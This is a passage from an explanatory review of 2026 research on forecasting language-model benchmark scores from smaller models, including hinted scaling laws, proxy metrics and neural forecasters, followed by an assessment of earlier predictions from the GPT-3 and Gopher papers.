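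Four other papers from 2026 use more information than a simple curve does. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues) gave small models hints and used the results to predict how larger models would do without hints. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues) measured how well models predict the text of an expert's solution. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues) trained a small neural network to forecast the rest of a model's training run from its first fifth. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues) estimated the best score that developers can expect from a given amount of training compute.

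| Paper | What it forecasts | Range of extrapolation in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K score of the largest model in a family | 1,000-fold | Under 3 points (13 for a simple curve) |
| Patel and colleagues | Accuracy later in training | 18-fold | About half that of earlier methods |
| Hu and colleagues | Accuracy on 66 tasks later in the same training run | Up to 5-fold | 2.0 points on average (3.6 for a simple curve) |
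| Zhang and colleagues | Upper limit on the scores of newer models | None | Share of models below the limit within 2 points of its target on four of six tasks |

The hints are meant for cases where all the small models score close to zero. In one version, the prompt includes a worked solution with some words hidden. With half the words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7% on GSM8K, whereas models in the same family scored near zero without hints up to about 10²² operations. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one S-curve to all the results, treating extra help much like extra scale, and used it to predict scores without help.

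For the forecast in the table, the hints came from a second model, which had the solution in its prompt and influenced each token the small model wrote. The researchers used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, while the target model was trained with 10²³ and scored 25.9%. Across several model families and three mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, their forecasts had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 points for simple curves.

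This is the best evidence so far that someone could forecast a late rise from models that show almost no sign of it. A thousandfold range would also cover the gap between the two largest models in all three original families. But van Adrichem and colleagues worked with models that already existed. In their main comparisons, they also left out cases where every model in a family scored zero, because they considered prediction trivial there. A developer wouldn't know in advance that every score would be zero, and would need to know how often the method predicts a rise that never comes.

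Patel and colleagues start from a similar idea, that a model unable to solve a problem may still recognise a correct step. They calculated 80 measures from expert solutions, such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses. They used a weighted combination of these measures to rank 18 models on six hard benchmarks. The rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on ordinary web text. The result is more convincing because they chose the weights using different benchmarks from the ones they tested on. However, ranking existing models is easier than predicting the score of a larger one, so their 18-fold forecasts during training are more relevant here.

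The network that Hu and colleagues trained predicted scores more accurately than simple curves did, even though they gave the curves the model's true future loss. It was also more accurate than a version that used only average probabilities, which suggests that averaging loses useful information. But many of the scores it predicted hardly changed, so a small error on them doesn't show that the method could predict a jump. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training data was wrong by only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network.

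Zhang and colleagues used results from thousands of models to draw an S-curve that 98% of scores should fall below at each level of compute. They fitted it to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, within the same range of compute, so the test covered newer models but not larger ones. The error in the table barely penalises a limit that is far too high, because all the models would fall below it and it would miss the 98% target by only 2 points. On a measure that penalises limits that are too high as well as too low, the curve's error was about a fifth lower than that of a single limit that ignored compute.

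### How the early expectations fared

The GPT-3 paper correctly forecast what developers would add to text prediction. Brown and colleagues expected pure text prediction to run into limits, and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and images. OpenAI built GPT-4 to accept images and, after training it to predict text, used reinforcement learning with rewards based on people's judgements of its answers.

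Text prediction may not have reached its limits by then. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from the prediction stage, and that reinforcement learning made no difference on average to its scores on multiple-choice exam questions. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4 already scored almost twice as high as GPT-3 on MMLU. OpenAI didn't say how much of this gain came from a larger model and how much from better training text.

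Zhang and colleagues found that the value of further training depends on the task. Models that had only learned to predict text were already close to the best scores for their compute on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but well below them on hard mathematics and instruction following. Brown and colleagues' expectation has held up better for mathematics and instruction following than for knowledge. They gave no date or model size, so their expectation is hard to prove wrong.

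Rae and colleagues doubted that scale alone would bring breakthroughs in certain kinds of mathematics, and models have since become much better at the subject. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best open models trained with 10²⁴ operations can solve about 54% of the problems at the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of contest problems. That amount of compute is twice Gopher's, less than half of PaLM's, and far less than a developer could use in 2026.

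Scale alone can't account for this improvement. The best score on these problems at a given amount of compute kept rising from one generation of models to the next, and the highest scores came after further training, which often includes reinforcement learning. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, helped by chain-of-thought prompting and by OpenAI's inclusion of part of the benchmark's training set in the model's training text. On the AMC 10, an American school mathematics contest, it scored in the bottom 12% of entrants.

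The progress in mathematics therefore doesn't show whether Rae and colleagues were right about scale alone. The closest thing to a test is the family of models that van Adrichem and colleagues used for their thousandfold forecast. These models learned only by predicting text and differed only in scale, and their GSM8K score rose from near zero at 10²² operations to 26% at 10²³. Scale can evidently produce a late rise in school mathematics scores when the training text and model design are suitable. But the largest of these models used only a fifth of Gopher's compute, so the result doesn't show what a larger Gopher would have learned. To find out, a developer would have to train much larger models on Gopher's original text without any of the newer methods, and no developer has much reason to pay for that.
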